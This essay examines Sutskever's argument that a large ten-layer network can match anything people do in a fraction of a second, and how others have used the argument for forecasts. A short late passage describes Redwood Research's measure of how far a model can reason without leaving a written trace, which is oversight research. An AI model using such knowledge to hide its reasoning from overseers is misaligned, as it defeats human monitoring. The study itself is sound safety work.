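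It also showed how much the way data is presented can affect training. When Sutskever and his coauthors fed in the English sentences backwards, a single network's score rose from 25.9 to 30.6, although the network's size and the information in each sentence stayed the same. They had no complete explanation, but suspected that reversal helped by putting the first English words right before the first French ones, which gave training some easy connections to start from. This fits Sutskever's account of blatant correlations rather well.

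### Altered images and brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues came closer to the 0.1 seconds of the hypothesis. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. They computed changes that fooled ten image-recognition networks at once, for example into labelling a cat as a dog, and then showed the images to 38 people. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast patterns meant to cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two labels.

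The changes affected people too. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones. The same changes did less damage when flipped upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the original changes than with the flipped ones. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane with changes that pushed networks towards "dog". They chose the label that the changes favoured more often than chance.

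People made some of the same mistakes as networks when they only glimpsed the altered pictures, though they generally recognised them correctly with unlimited time. This weakens the objection that networks make mistakes no person would make, because the hypothesis concerns only what people can do in 0.1 seconds, which leaves no time for a careful second look. However, the pictures fooled people much less dependably than they fooled two further networks, which got them wrong between 57% and 89% of the time. Participants also had over two seconds to respond, so they may have kept processing a picture after it disappeared.

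### Puzzles for small children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles of a kind that young children can solve, such as following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow or counting stacked blocks. Adults got 94.1% right. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. On a subset of 20 puzzles, most models did worse than the average three-year-old.

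Those results don't count against the hypothesis, because following a line through a maze is a slow task for people. The children had 45 minutes for 20 puzzles, or more than two minutes each. At 100 firings per second, that is time for over 13,000 steps, compared with the network's ten layers.

The gap has also mostly closed. In the model card *Kimi K3*, with results from July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own model, which has 93 layers. These models could write and run Python programs to examine the pictures, so part of the gain may come from the programs rather than from better weights.

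Chen and colleagues had suspected a flaw in the design of the models, which lose visual detail when they translate a picture into language before reasoning about it. They also trained a small model further on 1,400 similar puzzles, without changing its layers, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Better weights for that model had therefore existed before the extra training. But its score on tracing and tracking puzzles fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, which may reflect a limit of the design or only of this way of training it.

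### What it would take to refute the existence claim

A failed training run shows that one procedure did not find good weights. Refuting the existence claim requires ruling out every setting of the weights, and even a network with 1,000 weights of 4 bits each has about 10^1204 settings. That is far too many to try, so a refutation needs a proof.

Such proofs exist for very small networks. A single neuron that fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t cannot compute the parity of two bits. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so both weights must be larger than t. Since t is not negative, the sum of the weights is also larger than t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are 1, which it should not do.

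Nobody has a comparable proof for recognising a face, and it is hard to see how there could be one without an exact definition of which images show a face. Experiments could at most show that networks of many sizes, trained on varied data and by varied methods, repeatedly fail at a task that people really do perform in 0.1 seconds. Those failures would make it less likely that a suitable network exists, but one might still exist if training had failed to find the right weights.

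## What the argument has been used to predict

No failed training run can disprove Sutskever's argument, so the argument alone can't predict what engineers will build or when. People have still made forecasts from the speed of human thought by adding assumptions about training, data or the pace of progress. Sutskever acted on the argument before he gave talks about it.

### More steps in sequence

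In his 2015 interview with Beyer, Sutskever said he had been persuaded by how slow neurons are that a large network of 10 or 15 layers could "basically solve" vision. That belief led him to work with Alex Krizhevsky, who had written unusually fast code for running image networks on GPUs, and their network won ImageNet in 2012. The argument supported only the belief that a suitable network exists. Sutskever's confidence that he could train one came from earlier work with James Martens on a training method, which had convinced him that large, deep networks with plenty of data almost always succeed.

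Sutskever thought deep learning had beaten earlier methods because it does more computation in sequence. He therefore predicted that models that do even more of it would be "even more successful", and compared this to letting a parallel computer run for more steps.

The prediction goes beyond the argument. Slow neurons limit how much depth a fast task can require, but they give no reason to think that layers beyond that limit will help. The argument doesn't apply to slower tasks. Someone who thinks for a minute has time for 6,000 firings in a row, so ten layers may not be enough, though they might be if people are slow at the task for reasons that don't affect a network.

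Image recognition fits this reading fairly well. The best vision networks were getting deeper every year and had reached about 25 steps, and Sutskever was amazed that such "very vague, intuitive arguments" matched this. Networks continued to get deeper later in 2015, but by then extra layers were adding little.

Sutskever's own example of more sequential computation was attention, a mechanism that lets a network select which parts of its input to use. He expected it to let the same network run for much longer. Attention became dominant in the field, but at first it reduced sequential computation. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, uses attention to process all the words of a text at once. It therefore needs no more steps to process a hundred words than ten, whereas Sutskever's translation network processed words one at a time.

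Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, brought back sequential computation. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes another forward pass that depends on the tokens before it. If a model with 93 layers writes 10,000 tokens, the computation passes through 930,000 layers in sequence. A person whose neurons fire 100 times per second would need more than two and a half hours for that many steps. Accuracy in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming often rises as models write more, although further text adds little once the answer has effectively settled. Sutskever's prediction about reasoning was therefore right, although he had not described this way of achieving it.

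### Ng's one-second rule

Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team and then ran AI at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business executives a similar rule in November 2016. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), he wrote that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person under a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

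Ng's article doesn't mention neurons, and by Sutskever's arithmetic, Ng's full second would require a hundred layers rather than ten. More importantly, Ng also predicts when automation will come, and the speed of neurons doesn't imply that it will come soon. He relied on the commercial record of networks trained on labelled examples, so his rule is about what networks can be trained to do. He warned that training takes many examples, up to hundreds of thousands of pictures for a photo tagger and tens of thousands of hours of audio for speech recognition.

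The words "typical person" make Ng's rule a safer prediction. If most people can do a task, thousands of them can label examples, but a skill that only one radiologist has leaves few examples to train on. Fortune (2017) dropped this restriction when it reported that the rule covers mental tasks that "a human" can perform in less than a second.

Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects AI predictions it considers wrong, lists Ng's rule among them, saying that five years later the automation of one-second tasks "remained narrow and brittle" in most real-world domains. The site chose the 2021 deadline itself, and that deadline excludes everything since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Still, a network that makes a judgement correctly in a test may not be reliable enough to use at work. Ng partly anticipated this when he wrote that one-second tasks often belong to a larger process and that working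 out how they connect to it matters too.

### The Test of Time talk

NeurIPS made an exception in 2024 and gave its Test of Time award to two papers, one of them Sutskever's translation paper. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) justified the exception in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* by citing the papers' "undeniable influence". Sutskever accepted the award in Vancouver on 13 December with a talk that revisited his slides from 2014. An unedited English transcript appears in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, a post on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN.

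Sutskever restated the hypothesis with "a fraction of a second" in place of 0.1 seconds. It rests on the premise that artificial and biological neurons are similar, or at least not too different, which he called the deep learning "dogma". He said that anyone who accepts this premise can take the neural connections of a person who does the task and embed them in an artificial network.

Sutskever did not defend the premise in the talk, so "dogma" is a fair word for it. The weaker wording, that artificial and biological neurons are "not too different", is easier to accept, but if they are only roughly similar, ten layers may be too few.

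Sutskever and his colleagues focused on ten-layer networks because those were the ones they knew how to train, so they emphasised what people do in a fraction of a second. With more layers, he added, "you could do more". They started with the depth they had and worked out how much human time it covered, which is the reverse of the slide's order. By the same calculation, a 93-layer model covers 0.93 seconds if artificial neurons match real ones. If copying each real neuron takes five to eight layers, 93 layers cover only 12 to 19 firings, or 0.12 to 0.19 seconds.

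The team had given each layer its own GPU, which made training 3.5 times faster on eight GPUs, but Sutskever no longer thought this wise. He said the claim on one slide, that anyone with a big enough network and dataset was guaranteed success, was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting better.

Sutskever thought connectionism was the idea that had truly lasted. He said that if an artificial neuron is even roughly like a biological one, then a very large network, perhaps somewhat smaller than the brain, could be configured to do "pretty much all the things" that people do. This claim is much larger than the hypothesis because it isn't limited to what a person does in a fraction of a second. Supporting it requires that artificial neurons resemble biological ones and that a network can run for as long as a person thinks,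 but the slowness of biological neurons is no longer part of the argument. He also named a remaining difference, which is that the brain works out how to reconfigure itself, while the best learning algorithms need about as many data points as a network has weights.

His next forecast drew the most attention. The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) reported him saying that pre-training, in which a large network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of data, "will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the data does not, because there is only one internet. This argument is about the supply of data and doesn't depend on any claim about neurons. The possible successors he listed were agents, synthetic data and extra computation at the time of answering, as in OpenAI's o1 model.

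Sutskever also showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in mammals. Extinct human relatives such as Neanderthals lie on a line with a different slope from the line for other mammals, and he took this as a precedent for finding a new way to scale AI. Like the neuron argument, the graph suggests that something is possible without showing how to do it.

Near the end he returned to the 0.1 seconds, saying that deep learning had been predictable because it had been "replicating human intuition", the kind of processing the brain does in a 0.1-second reaction. In the cleaner text of this passage in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he calls such processing a "gut feeling". He said that systems would become less predictable the more they reasoned. His evidence was that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players.

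This has some merit, because people can usually tell at once what a network should answer on tasks they do at a glance, and they lose that check when the answer depends on a thousand intermediate steps. The chess example is weaker because it mixes reasoning with skill. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's move even if the grandmaster spends only a second on it. Sutskever gave no schedule for any of this: "I'm not saying how by the way and I'm not saying when".

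### From one second to twelve hours

By the time of the talk, forecasters had already begun to sort tasks by how long people need to do them, using times much longer than a fraction of a second. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions, a one-minute AGI answers questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI sits exams and diagnoses patients. Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs.

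Ngo's post does not mention Sutskever, and his reasoning does not involve neurons. He expected long tasks to be harder because staying coherent over time is difficult and training on long tasks takes more computing power and time. When a commenter asked about tasks that last several days, Ngo offered a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put such tasks six or seven years away. The commenter expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, because AI that could do half-hour tasks would speed up AI research.

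Another commenter objected that the time someone takes to answer a question doesn't include the time it took to learn how. The physicist Ed Witten can answer questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions he built up over many years. Ngo replied that one would have to cherry-pick such questions. The objection also applies to Ng's rule, though less strongly, because Ng restricted it to typical people. Sutskever's hypothesis covers Witten just as it covers the lone radiologist, but Witten's years of study matter a great deal for a forecast, because a network has to acquire the equivalent through training.

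METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used the time people take on tasks to measure what models can do. Its March 2025 announcement of the measure linked to Ngo's post. METR gave software tasks to skilled people, paid them extra for speed or success, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It then gave the tasks to models with no time limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

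GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but this figure is rough because METR had few tasks that long. These horizons are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR revised its tasks in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. At least on software, this is far faster than Ngo guessed, and the commenter who expected acceleration looks more accurate.

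### What fits in one forward pass

These horizons provide little evidence for or against the deep learning hypothesis, because METR limits neither the model's time nor, in practice, how much it writes. In twelve hours of human work, neurons could fire over four million times one after another, and no model does that many steps in one forward pass. A closer test forbids chain of thought, so the model has to answer a maths question immediately.

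In one version of this test, the experimenter inserts filler tokens, unrelated to the problem, before the answer. The filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but adds no sequential steps, because the model never writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Models released before 2024 could not use filler, but many recent ones do substantially better at maths with it. They have evidently learned to use extra width (the "big" in Sutskever's hypothesis) at a fixed depth (the "ten-layer").

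Few people solve such problems in 0.1 seconds, so the argument gave no reason to expect a model's immediate answers to be right. When they are right, the model has needed fewer steps than the time a person takes would suggest. Multiplying a person's time in seconds by 100 is therefore a poor way to estimate the depth required for tasks that take a person longer than a fraction of a second.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a method in 2026 for counting the steps a model can take without writing anything down. The method builds on "opaque serial depth", a measure that Redwood credits to a paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. That paper defines it as the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. Redwood uses depth as a proxy for how much a model could reason without leaving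 a written trace. Sutskever had a different purpose, and the measure seems to resemble his argument only in form.

### Why the brain gives no date

Sutskever made his broadest version of the argument in a 2025 speech at the University of Toronto, where he was receiving an honorary degree. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the brain is a biological computer, so "why can't the digital computer, a digital ..." He left out the limits on layers and time, and this version needs only the premises that what the brain does is computation and that a digital computer can carry out the same computation. Many people accept both premises, but the premises don't establish how large the computer would have to be or how anyone would program or train it.

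Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, when he spoke to Patel that November, and his main concern was training. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well will, he said, probably have the better career. He also said that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours.

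Evolution might explain how well people learn to drive, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. It is a less plausible explanation for mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. Sutskever concluded that people may have a better way of learning, and called their existence "a proof that it can be done". He thus extended the argument from what a network can compute to how well a machine can learn. The conclusion is still only that such a learner is possible. The argument gives no method for building one, just as the earlier argument from slow neurons gave no method for setting a network's weights.

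When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045. He gave no calculation. He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", and later clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. His forecast is mostly a guess about how soon researchers will find the missing part. He has inside knowledge of that research, and also a financial interest in it through his company, which has raised $3 billion to pursue it.

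The brain's existence isn't enough to predict a date. Human neurons were just as slow in 1982, when Feldman and Ballard published their constraint, as when Krizhevsky and Sutskever won ImageNet thirty years later. Someone who reasoned from the brain alone would have predicted the same wait in both years, giving two dates thirty years apart. Facts about the brain can persuade a person who thought "never" to think "some day", but predicting a date requires a premise about something that changes, such as the cost of computing or the rate at which researchers find better training methods.

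METR's measurements include a rate of change, which *METR Time Horizons* uses to suggest a median of three years until AGI. But the same post predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.
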